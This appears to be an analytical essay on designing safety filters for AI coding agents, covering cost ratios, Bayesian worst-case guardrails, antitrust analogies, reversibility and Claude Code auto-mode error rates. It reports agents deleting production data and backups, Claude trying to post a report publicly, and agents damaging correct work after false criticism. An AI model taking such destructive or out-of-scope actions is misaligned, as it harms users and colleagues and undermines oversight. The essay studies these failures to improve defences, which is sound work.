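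AI agents don't pay to propose an action, so the cost of a trial has no real equivalent. But users may give an agent riskier work once they see that the filter lets more through, which would raise the base rate of harmful actions. A designer who relaxes a filter should therefore measure the base rate again.

### What enters each price for an AI agent

Hours of work are a reasonable unit for measuring both missed harms and false blocks with a coding agent, since most of what the agent can destroy or the filter can delay is work. Harms to health or privacy need a different unit, or a defensible way to convert them into hours.

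How heavily to weigh a missed harm depends above all on whether anyone can reverse it. If a user can restore a deleted file from its version history, the harm is the time it takes to notice the loss and restore the file. If not, the user has to recreate the contents, which may be impossible. Backups reduce the harm only if the agent can't reach them, and the agent that wiped a production volume in nine seconds could reach the backups.

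The weight of a missed harm should grow in proportion to the number of people affected. If the agent deletes a branch on the user's laptop, one person may lose half a day, but if it deletes one on a shared server, ten colleagues may each lose half a day. People with pancreatic cancer might accept a lax test for new drugs because they get the effective drugs along with the useless ones, but the colleagues gain nothing from the agent's speed and never agreed to the risk. A survey of the agent's users would leave out the colleagues' losses, so the designer has to add them at full value.

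Rare, very large losses can make up most of the average loss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 missed deletions cause a loss of one hour each and the other causes a loss of 20,000 hours. The average is 21 hours, but a team looking at its own incident log would probably see only one-hour losses and estimate the average at one hour. It needs to look at other companies' accidents too. If the worst case would close the company, the average doesn't offer much reassurance, and it may be better not to give the agent the power to delete at all.

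A false block mainly wastes working time, and how much depends on whether anyone is there to respond. Suppose nine false blocks in ten delay an attentive user by two minutes, and the tenth stops an unattended run and sets the work back two hours. The average delay is about 14 minutes, 12 of which come from the unattended runs. Letting the agent work on other tasks while it waits for an answer would remove much of that lost time without changing the threshold.

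A false block can also lead a user to switch the filter off, which lets every later harm through. If this happens after one false block in 1,000, and the filter would have saved that user 50 hours of damage, each false block causes an average of three more minutes of damage. This risk is real, but designers should be wary of arguments that use it to justify relaxing the filter, because a high enough guess about how many users will switch it off can justify almost any relaxation. An employer can also reduce the risk by controlling who may switch the filter off.

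### A separate ratio for each class of action

A scratch file and a production database (the live database a company's customers depend on) need different ratios. The table below uses illustrative times and assumes that every false block wastes six minutes. A wrongly deleted scratch file takes 12 minutes to recreate. Losing a production database wastes 2,000 hours, or 20 if there is a backup the agent can't reach. One in 1,000 proposed scratch-file deletions is a mistake, as is one in 100 proposed production database deletions. The filter has a d′ of 4 in every case.

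| Deletion | Cost ratio | Block when the probability of harm exceeds | Safe deletions blocked | Harmful deletions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch file | 2 | 33% | 0.02% | 33% |
| Production database, safe backup | 200 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Production database, no backup | 20,000 | 0.005% | 25% | 0.04% |

The filter should almost never block the deletion of scratch files, even though this means missing a third of the mistaken deletions. For a production database with no backup, it should be strict enough that it blocks a quarter of good deletions. That rate would be intolerable for an everyday command, but people rarely need to delete a production database and can spare six minutes to confirm it.

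Neither threshold works well for both classes. With the scratch-file threshold, the filter would miss a third of mistaken production deletions, and the resulting loss would average more than six hours per proposed production deletion, counting both safe and mistaken ones. With the strictest threshold, it would block a quarter of all safe scratch-file deletions, and users would soon want to turn it off.

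The cost ratios can be approximate. The threshold moves with the logarithm of the ratio, so doubling the ratio in the last row raises the share of safe deletions blocked only from 25% to 31%. A designer can therefore start with a few classes whose ratios differ by a factor of ten or more, and split a class if it turns out to contain very different cases, as "prostate cancer" did.

Sometimes the filter can't tell which class an action belongs to, such as when a delete command points to a location the conversation never specifies. The weight given to a missed harm should then reflect what the location might hold. If there is a 1% chance that it holds the production database and no backup exists, the expected loss from a mistaken deletion is about 20 hours. A missed harm should therefore count about 200 times as much as a false block, even if the target is probably a scratch file.

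## Blocking when the estimate of risk is itself uncertain

Blocking whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + R) works only if the designer can trust that probability. Often the evidence fits several accounts of the situation, each with a different risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses the highest risk among the accounts that are still plausible, rather than an average, and rejects the action if that risk is too high.

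They explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the committee's average prediction of harm may be much too low, but the highest prediction is at least as high as the right one. Real theories aren't equally credible, so the guardrail gives each one a prior probability, updates it as observations arrive, and excludes theories whose updated probability (the posterior) is too small.

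### A directory that might be production data

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a directory, and "harm" means that somebody loses data they need.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A colleague's drafts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| A link to production data | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The last column adds up to an average risk of about 0.023, so a filter that blocks above 0.1 allows the deletion. Under the cautious rule, the filter blocks the deletion if the production hypothesis counts as plausible, because it then uses a risk of 0.9. Otherwise the highest remaining risk is 0.05, and the filter allows the deletion.

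A parameter, α, sets how improbable a hypothesis can be before the filter ignores it. The filter ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. A lower α makes the filter more cautious. The filter keeps the production hypothesis if α is 0.02 or less, and the drafts hypothesis if α is about 0.08 or less. At α = 1, it keeps only the most probable hypothesis.

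### What the two bounds guarantee

The simpler result assumes that the observations are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from a distribution that never changes. It also assumes a countable set of distinct hypotheses that includes the true one, with a prior above zero. The rule doesn't use α. The filter finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as its estimate. After enough observations, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, so another hypothesis can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. From then on, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

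For the directory, this rule selects the hypothesis that it holds production data and blocks the deletion. It would allow the deletion only once the posterior probability of production data fell below about 0.0045. The proof shows that some number of observations is enough but doesn't give that number, so a designer can't tell whether the filter has reached it.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. The non-i.i.d. result doesn't assume independence, but it still requires the true hypothesis to have a prior above zero. The designer chooses an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and sets α below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the plausible hypotheses is at least as high as the true harm probability, for every action at every time. The proof shows that the true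 hypothesis's posterior is unlikely ever to fall below δ times its prior, so the filter is unlikely ever to discard it.

This guarantee holds from the first action, but it requires a very small α. If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005. The filter would then keep blocking the deletion until the posterior for production data fell from 2% to about 0.005%. The designer must also guess the prior of the true hypothesis, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

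### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if any single reward is too large. The explosion represents a conflict between safety and what a user wants, such as profit. A hidden pattern of ten binary values sets each arm's average reward, which gives 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at the start. The agent favours arms it expects to give high rewards and learns from each reward. An episode lasts up to 25 turns, but ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

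Across 10,000 episodes, the α rule with α near 0 rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk generally earned more reward, but with a limit of 0.1 and a high α, explosions ended so many episodes early that reward began to fall. At middle values of α, the rule performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average. The i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, was about as conservative as the α rule with a low α.

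The plain average with a strict limit produced no explosions, so the experiment gives little reason to use the worst plausible hypothesis instead. But the game favours averaging, because the experimenters drew the hidden pattern from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which guaranteed that the averaged probabilities were well calibrated. Worst-case reasoning is more valuable when the prior is wrong, and the experiment didn't test that case.

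A limit on the risk of each action doesn't cap the total risk of a long session. Even a guardrail that knew the true hypothesis had many explosions at a limit of 0.1, because 25 turns with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The experimenters also checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true explosion probability of one half, the estimate was usually too low, so the bound held mostly on less dangerous arms. Designers should test such a bound separately on dangerous actions.

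### When one hypothesis blocks everything

Suppose the production hypothesis applied to every folder in the agent's workspace. A filter that counted the hypothesis as plausible would block every deletion, even though the average risk of each was only about 2%. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists this "overcautiousness" among the open problems.

More data may not resolve uncertainty about risk. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories could fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still class harmless actions as harmful. For example, the hypothesis that deletions cause damage nobody ever observes predicts the same observations as the hypothesis that they cause no damage, so no observation can distinguish the two. The filter can make this worse by blocking actions whose results would show whether they are harmful. Bengio and colleagues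 suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, but they don't bound how much useful work the agent would lose.

Economists have found a similar problem with worst-case rules. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) gives conditions under which doing nothing is the only policy that minimises the worst-case loss. In its two simple models, a cautious Bayesian rule does much better than inaction in most cases, and the rule's worst-case loss is often close to the minimum. A designer who compares filters only on their worst case could therefore reject a much more useful filter for a small gain in safety.

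Sometimes, though, it is right to keep a hypothesis that the data can't rule out. Suppose a filter learns about harm from an incident log. "Harm is damage to users" and "harm is whatever the log records" predict the same entries while the log works. If an agent disabled the log, later data would favour the wrong definition. A small enough α keeps both definitions in the plausible set, so the filter can block the first attempt if disabling the log is harmful under the correct definition.

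### Counting caution twice

The cost ratio R is meant to measure how bad a missed harm is, but teams may also raise it because they fear dangers they haven't thought of. If they then use the highest plausible probability of harm, they count the same fear twice.

Suppose a team estimates from past losses that a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false block, then raises the ratio to 100 to allow for the unknown. The agent proposes an action, and three hypotheses, with the same posteriors as before, give it a 0.1%, 0.2% and 3% probability of harm. The average weighted by those posteriors is about 0.17%, and the worst case is 3%.

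| Probability used | R = 20: block above 4.8% | R = 100: block above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 0.17% | Allow | Allow |
| Worst plausible, 3% | Allow | **Block** |

The filter blocks this action only when both precautions are applied. The team raised the ratio of the harm from a missed bad action to the harm from a false block fivefold, and the worst-case probability is 18 times the average. Together, these adjustments have the same effect as making the original ratio about 90 times higher. Blocking at the average risk of 0.17% makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 600 times as bad as a false block, which nobody on the team believes.

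To avoid this, a team that uses the worst plausible probability should base R on its best estimate of the actual loss. It may not need the worst case at all. If it trusts its posterior, averaging over the hypotheses minimises expected loss and already weights the alarming hypothesis by its probability. The 0.1 limit in the directory example corresponds to an R of only 9, and at any R above about 43, the filter would block that deletion using the average probability. Using the worst plausible hypothesis is therefore justified only if the team distrusts its posterior, however large the loss would be.

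### Objections and LawZero's later design

The most obvious objection is that nobody has an oracle that can supply these posteriors. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, so that most of the calculation happens before the filter runs. Bengio argues that, given more computing power, such estimates can approach the true posterior without more data. But finding the set of plausible hypotheses is harder than estimating the posterior, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Ordinary language models are a doubtful substitute. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which the models' probability judgements broke simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one.

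LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build a suitable predictor, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from a fixed dataset in which most statements are labelled as somebody's claim rather than as fact. Training never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers. The predictor is still under development, and LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

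Another objection is that the true hypothesis may be missing from the set. The 2024 paper illustrates this with the equivalent of a fair coin. If the only hypotheses are that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount, the posterior swings between them forever. The 2026 paper allows any causal model that someone could write in language, mathematics or code, with a prior that strongly favours short descriptions. This makes the truth less likely to be missing, but under the α rule the filter would have to consider a huge number of alarming hypotheses, because α would have to be tiny. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a true model that takes 100 bits has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller than that.

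Somebody also has to specify what counts as harm. The 2024 paper doesn't need a written definition, only data that carry information about harm, but it leaves the source of those data to future work. In the 2026 design, people describe the harmful event in ordinary language and the predictor spreads its probability over the possible meanings. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a definition that withstands optimisation pressure might amount to solving the alignment problem, but argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail. That argument is reasonable for a harm like "somebody loses data they need", but much less so for vaguer harms.

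The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm instead of searching for the worst plausible hypothesis. It withholds an answer when releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, which the designer chooses conservatively to allow for errors in the estimate. An alarming hypothesis now raises the estimate only in proportion to its posterior probability, so it is less likely to make the guardrail block everything, but the guardrail loses the α rule's bound on the true risk.

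Ranking risks by log-odds can also give odd results. An increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 multiplies the odds by 100, while an increase from 10% to 50% multiplies them by 9. The guardrail would therefore block the action with the tiny risk first, unless the designer treats all probabilities below some floor as equal, as the paper allows.

The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Nobody can directly calculate either number. The argument that the share is tiny applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, but a coding agent can destroy a database after one wrong approval. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or planted instructions. So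 it addresses the fear that the filter itself has hidden goals, but is little help in estimating how often an honest filter will miss a harmful command.

### Agents that ask for help

The α rule developed from work on agents that can hand a decision to a person. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects models of the world, most probable first, until they cover a set share of its posterior. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those models. In the directory example, a share of 95% would leave out the production hypothesis and 99% would include it.

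This agent asks its mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do better. At each step it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of deferring falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. These results again assume that the true world is in the agent's set of models, and the calculations are intractable in general.

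*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a person and asks for help more often the more its models of that person disagree. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks for help. If one model gives the person an 80% chance of deleting a file and a 20% chance of archiving it, and another gives 30% and 70%, the agent deletes the file 30% of the time, archives it 20% of the time and asks for help the other 50%.

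In a simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, an imitator with an α of 10⁻¹⁴ asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. In the slot-machine game a very low α stopped nearly all activity, but here the imitator could keep working because each answer reduced its need to ask again. Requests to a coding agent vary much more than three clients' tastes in restaurants, so it would probably need to ask more often. The simulated travel agent also never answered carelessly, whereas people who approve a coding agent's prompts grow less careful over time.

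## Choosing the default and who must justify an exception

Sometimes a filter has too little evidence to estimate an action's risk, and no person is available to decide. The filter still has to allow or block the action, so its designer has to choose a default in advance. Judges face the same problem when they can't tell whether a company's conduct harms competition. American antitrust lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether courts should allow or prohibit conduct in such cases, and much of their reasoning applies to filters.

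### Counting the cost of deciding

*The Error Cost Approach to Section 2 Legal Standards* (Hylton, 2009) describes error-cost analysis as choosing the legal standard that minimises the total expected cost of false convictions and false acquittals. This applies the same threshold calculation to a legal rule. *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) adds the cost of running the legal system, including trials and lawyers. A crude rule can then be better than an accurate one, because investigating every case may cost more than the mistakes it would prevent.

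Errors also affect people who never go to court. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, imagines severe punishments for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Everyone would comply and the courts would make no mistakes, but a doctor might not stop there to save a life. A strict action filter can do the same hidden harm if users stop giving the agent tasks they expect the filter to block, since those tasks never appear in the filter's logs.

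According to Baker, Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick brought this way of thinking into mainstream antitrust in 1979, in an article on predatory pricing. A predator sells at a loss to drive out a rival, then raises its prices, but the initial price cut is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. Joskow and Klevorick proposed a two-stage test. The court first examines the market's structure, including the firm's market power and how easily new competitors could enter. If a predator couldn't keep prices high afterwards, the court dismisses the case. Otherwise it examines the firm's conduct, mainly by comparing its prices with its costs.

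An example from Easterbrook shows why a simple first stage is useful. Suppose 5% of "tying" arrangements, in which a firm sells one product only to people who buy another, are harmful, and courts are wrong 10% of the time. Of 1,000 arrangements, courts would condemn 45 harmful ones and 95 beneficial ones. If a structural check first dismissed 80% of the beneficial arrangements and, by mistake, 10% of the harmful ones, courts would hold 235 trials instead of 1,000. They would condemn about 40 harmful arrangements and 19 beneficial ones, assuming the two stages make errors independently.

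For an agent, the equivalent first question is whether an action could do lasting damage. If it couldn't, there is little reason to spend time working out what the user meant.

### Easterbrook's case for permitting

Easterbrook thought that courts usually know too little to judge a business practice. Firms try many practices and keep the ones that work, often without knowing why they work. A successful practice hurts competitors, who sue before economists have explained it. Judges tend to forbid the practice if the firm's explanation doesn't persuade them, but Easterbrook argued that they should usually permit it.

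He argued that most cooperation between firms is beneficial, so a practice that nobody understands is probably harmless. He also argued that mistaken permission corrects itself, because a monopolist's high prices eventually attract rivals who undercut it, but a mistaken condemnation lasts, because the precedent stops every other firm from using the practice. Firms accused later tend to deny using it rather than defend it, so judges seldom hear the argument that would change their minds.

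His remaining reason is that a wrongly permitted monopoly often does less damage than a wrongly condemned improvement. Suppose a product sells 100 units at $10 each. If a monopolist raises the price by $1 and loses ten sales, society loses roughly $5. A practice that cuts production costs by 1% saves $10, because it saves money on every unit. But this comparison leaves out the extra $90 that the remaining buyers pay, because the seller gains what they lose. The argument is much weaker for anyone who cares mainly about the buyers.

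Easterbrook supported an outright ban on competitors agreeing on a price without combining any of their operations, because such agreements are almost always harmful. For practices with possible benefits, he gave the plaintiff the burden of proof, so the plaintiff would lose if the evidence was inadequate. The plaintiff would have to show that the defendant had market power and could profit by harming consumers. The court would then check whether rival firms used different methods, whether output had fallen, and whether the plaintiff was a competitor, since competitors often sue over practices that benefit consumers. Only a case that passed all these checks would get a full investigation.

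US courts moved a long way in this direction. Baker describes how the Supreme Court relaxed the rules on manufacturers' restrictions on dealers in 1977, made predatory pricing harder to prove in 1986 and 1993, and overturned a nearly century-old ban on setting minimum resale prices in 2007. The Court never made these practices legal in every case, but plaintiffs now rarely win some kinds of claim.

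The U.S. Supreme Court explicitly favoured leniency in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required established telephone companies to share their networks with competitors, and the complaint alleged that Verizon had denied them proper access. The justices refused to treat this as an antitrust violation, writing that "the cost of false positives counsels against an undue expansion of § 2 liability" (§ 2 is the law against monopolisation). They also noted that telecommunications regulators had already penalised Verizon and ordered it to report regularly on its performance, so an antitrust case would add little. A filter designer can make the same argument for leniency, but only after checking that another control, such as a sandbox, would stop the harm.

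### Whether market power corrects itself

Baker accepts the method but rejects the assumptions that antitrust conservatives put into it. He cites Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and 28% lasted at least ten. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would presumably have lasted longer if left to the market. Dominant firms such as IBM and Kodak kept their positions for decades. Some also blocked the competition that was supposed to end their dominance, as Microsoft did when it excluded rival browsers that threatened Windows.

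Baker also argues that bad precedents don't last especially long. The Supreme Court abandoned one mistaken ruling after seven years and overruled another after ten. These two cases are weak evidence, because the ban on minimum resale prices lasted 96 years, although the Court narrowed it after eight. A precedent can also affect every industry, while a cartel usually raises prices in one. The cartel figures are strong evidence against the claim that monopoly corrects itself quickly, but they don't show that it generally outlasts legal error.

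Easterbrook conceded that markets might take a long time to correct themselves. Other defenders say that competition limits the size and duration of monopoly profits, without claiming that it cures every problem. They also worry that a mistaken condemnation can deter innovation, including products that nobody has built yet. Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook* presents his thesis mainly as a demand that antitrust law reflect its own institutional limits. That defence survives even if markets correct themselves slowly, but it also needs a claim about base rates or costs, because ignorance alone is no reason to permit rather than forbid.

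Some positions fall in between. A 2020 article in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's policy magazine, keeps Easterbrook's method but calls for adjusting his view of the relative harms and proposes four new screening tests. *Antitrust Error* (Devlin and Jacobs, 2010) rejects the general presumption in favour of permitting and proposes separate rules for different kinds of conduct.

Both sides can find support in two court decisions from 2025. In November, a federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly in social networking, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. The case concerned Meta's 2012 purchase of Instagram and 2014 purchase of WhatsApp, so any correction had taken about a decade. In September, another judge declined to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He had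 earlier found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, and he ordered it to share some search data with rivals.

Devlin and Jacobs make the stronger argument. Errors correct themselves at such different speeds in different markets that a single presumption will often be wrong. Separate defaults are also easier to set for an agent than for a company, because a designer can test whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it.

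### When the lean reverses

Most of a coding agent's actions are safe, so Easterbrook's point about base rates favours allowing an unfamiliar one. He also argues that wrongly allowing a practice is easier to correct, and often does less harm, than wrongly condemning one. For an agent, that holds only if someone can undo the action.

A false block is usually easy to correct. In Claude Code, the user can open a list of recently denied actions and press a key to let the agent retry one. Often the user doesn't need to do anything, because the agent receives a reason for the refusal and, according to Anthropic, usually finds another path. Devlin and Jacobs similarly argue that a firm that can't use its best practice will use the next best, so society loses only the difference between them.

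An action filter should block irreversible actions by default, because a missed harm, such as a deleted backup, can't be undone, whereas a mistaken block can. When an action is reversible, both kinds of error are easy to correct and harm is rare, so the filter should allow it by default. This is why Claude Code automatically allows edits inside the project, which users can review through version control.

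Some false blocks have lasting effects. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks for help, or the process ends if there is no user interface. A standing company-wide rule that denies a type of command lasts longer, blocking every legitimate use until an administrator changes it. A designer should therefore want better evidence for a standing rule than for a single block.

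It is also hard to tell which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can reverse. It counts an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The paper's system treats any tool call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. By default, it asks for approval unless an action only reads data or is exactly reversible.

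People can easily disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed 150 of the 536 classified tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, he agreed with the original class for 75 and chose a less reversible one for 67. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it.

Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits someone else had made since. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. A backup therefore justifies a permissive default only if restoring it won't destroy newer work.

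Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their system would have asked for approval. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that asked about actions that changed data. The classes therefore did not reduce interruptions in this test. Saving copies of files before changing them removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests. The system covered all 29 of the harmful actions they could trace to an attack, while the simpler rule covered 18. It covered the other 11 only because it treated web requests as a way to leak data the agent had read.

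### Who has to produce the evidence

A default can allow exceptions, and then somebody has to justify them. In Claude Code, the user's own words do most of this work. Since the classifier treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised, it needs evidence that the user asked for the action. Anthropic's current documentation sets out the order in which the classifier applies its rules:

1. "Hard deny" rules block an action whatever the user has said.
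2. "Soft deny" rules block destructive actions unless an exception applies.
3. "Allow" rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules.
4. A user's explicit request for the exact action overrides any remaining soft-deny rule.

The built-in exceptions cover routine work, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. Anthropic's original description included a rule that blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow this but still block pushes that overwrite history or include a secret. This applies Easterbrook's approach on a small scale by permitting a mostly useful category of action and banning its dangerous forms.

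The burden of proof protects users only if the classifier enforces it. Anthropic examined harmful actions that its classifier had missed and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as a user's earlier approval of a similar action or a request for a "clean up" that didn't mention the destructive command.

A designer can demand stronger evidence for actions that are hard to undo. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested this on agents that had done a task correctly and were then falsely told they had made a mistake. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged the correct work about 42% of the time. A gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence, or the user confirmed a second time, cut this to about 12%. A written instruction to find such evidence first cut it to about 13%. An instruction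 is easier to add than a gate, but an agent can ignore it. Either safeguard will also delay some legitimate deletions, which the damage rate doesn't measure.

The evidence can also be a plan for undoing the action. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans a sequence of recovery steps and shows it to the reviewer before approval. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats an action as reversible because of a backup only after confirming that the backup exists. If the backup fails, the action returns to its original, stricter class. An agent's assurance that it could restore the data should not be enough evidence.

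### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgment

Some kinds of action aren't worth judging case by case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier is designed never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Deleting the page later would not have undone the leak if someone had already read it.

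The table compares the hours lost per 1,000 proposed actions under a fixed rule and under case-by-case judgment, for three invented categories. It assumes each false block wastes six minutes. The classifier blocks 1% of safe actions, misses 20% of harmful ones, and delays every action by 3.6 seconds.

| Category | Always allow | Always block | Judge each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting scratch files (1 harmful, losing 12 minutes) | **0.2** | 100 | 2 |
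| Deleting shared branches (10 harmful, losing 40 hours each) | 400 | 99 | **82** |
| Sending secrets to unknown sites (500 harmful, losing 200 hours each) | 100,000 | **50** | 20,000 |

Judging each action is better than blocking everything only for the shared branches, and the difference there is slight. For secrets, a total ban is far better than judging each upload, although half of the uploads it blocks are legitimate. These false blocks do little harm because a person can still carry out a legitimate upload in six minutes. If nobody could make an exception, each false block might do much more harm.

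Fixed rules are also more predictable. Easterbrook complained that when courts consider every circumstance, lawyers can't advise their clients and lawsuits drag on. One case over dealer territories lasted more than a decade, although the manufacturer sold only about 5% of America's television sets and had more than 100 rivals. A quick check of its market power could have ended the case at the start. Claude Code's classifier rules can also be unpredictable, because they are written in ordinary language and a model has to interpret them. A developer's "allow" entry can also override a company's soft-deny rule. Anthropic therefore tells companies to put absolute prohibitions in the fixed deny rules.

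A clear prohibition can also change what people attempt. Baker cites a study by Alexander MacKay and David Smith that compared US states after the Supreme Court ended the national ban on minimum resale prices. In the 15 states most likely to judge each case separately, prices usually rose more and sales fell more than in the nine most likely to keep a total ban. Baker concludes that the ban had deterred harmful agreements that case-by-case judgment did not, though other antitrust scholars dispute how much the study proves. A clear rule can also change what an AI agent attempts, because the agent can follow instructions even though it doesn't fear lawsuits. If a project's instruction file prohibits force-pushing, both Claude and the classifier read that rule, so Claude may never propose the command.

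## Measuring both errors in a working filter

Anthropic has published both error rates for a filter in everyday use, Claude Code's auto mode. Readers can use those rates to work out how bad a missed harm would have to be to justify the company's choice of operating point. In other tests of auto mode, and in OpenAI's tests of its own reviewing model, the share of missed harms ranged from under 1% to 81%, mostly because the tests counted different actions.

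### Two stages and their error rates

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, the classifier reviewed nearly all actions other than read-only ones and edits inside the project folder. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because the classifier would otherwise not review the commands most able to do damage.

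The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model processes the same input again, with only the final instruction changed, and reasons before deciding. Most actions never need this second stage, which takes fairly little compute because the system can reuse its earlier processing of almost all the text.

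Neither stage receives tool results, meaning the contents of files and web pages or the output of commands. This keeps text planted by an attacker from reaching the classifier directly, but it also withholds useful information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. When Anthropic tested giving the classifier the agent's messages and tool results too, it missed more dangerous actions. It missed the fewest when given only tool calls, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

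| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's mistaken blocks and about 11% of its correct ones. If the scores follow normal curves, the first stage has a d′ of about 2.9 and the full pipeline about 3.6. On the same assumption, raising the first stage's threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of safe actions would have worked much worse than adding the second stage, because the filter would have missed about 41% of dangerous actions.

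The 0.4% is a fairly solid number, at least for people who work the way Anthropic's employees do. The 17% is not. It amounts to 9 actions out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic needed cases where Claude had attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody had noticed, either by refusing the action or by flagging it afterwards. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same cases, so its 6.6% is probably optimistic. (No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so it may be an average over several runs.)

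The March figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since moved the default to Sonnet 5 and now shows the classifier whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. The company's August 2026 results include new catch rates but no new false-block rate, so March is still the only date with public figures for both errors.

### The cost ratio behind the choice

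Anthropic could have shipped the first stage alone, which misses far fewer harms. With a false block costing 1, a missed harm costing R and a base rate of p, the average cost per action is:

- No filter: pR
- Both stages: 0.004(1 − p) + 0.17pR
- First stage alone: 0.085(1 − p) + 0.066pR

Using both stages is cheaper than having no filter when 0.83pR is greater than 0.004(1 − p), or

**R > (0.004 / 0.83) × (1 − p) / p.**

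It is cheaper than the first stage alone when 0.104pR is less than 0.081(1 − p), or

**R < (0.081 / 0.104) × (1 − p) / p.**

Anthropic hasn't published a base rate, so p has to be assumed. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, (1 − p) / p is 9,999, and the full pipeline is the best of the three only when a missed harm is between about 48 and 7,800 times as bad as a false block. Assuming normal curves, its exact operating point would be optimal when a missed harm is about 470 times as bad.

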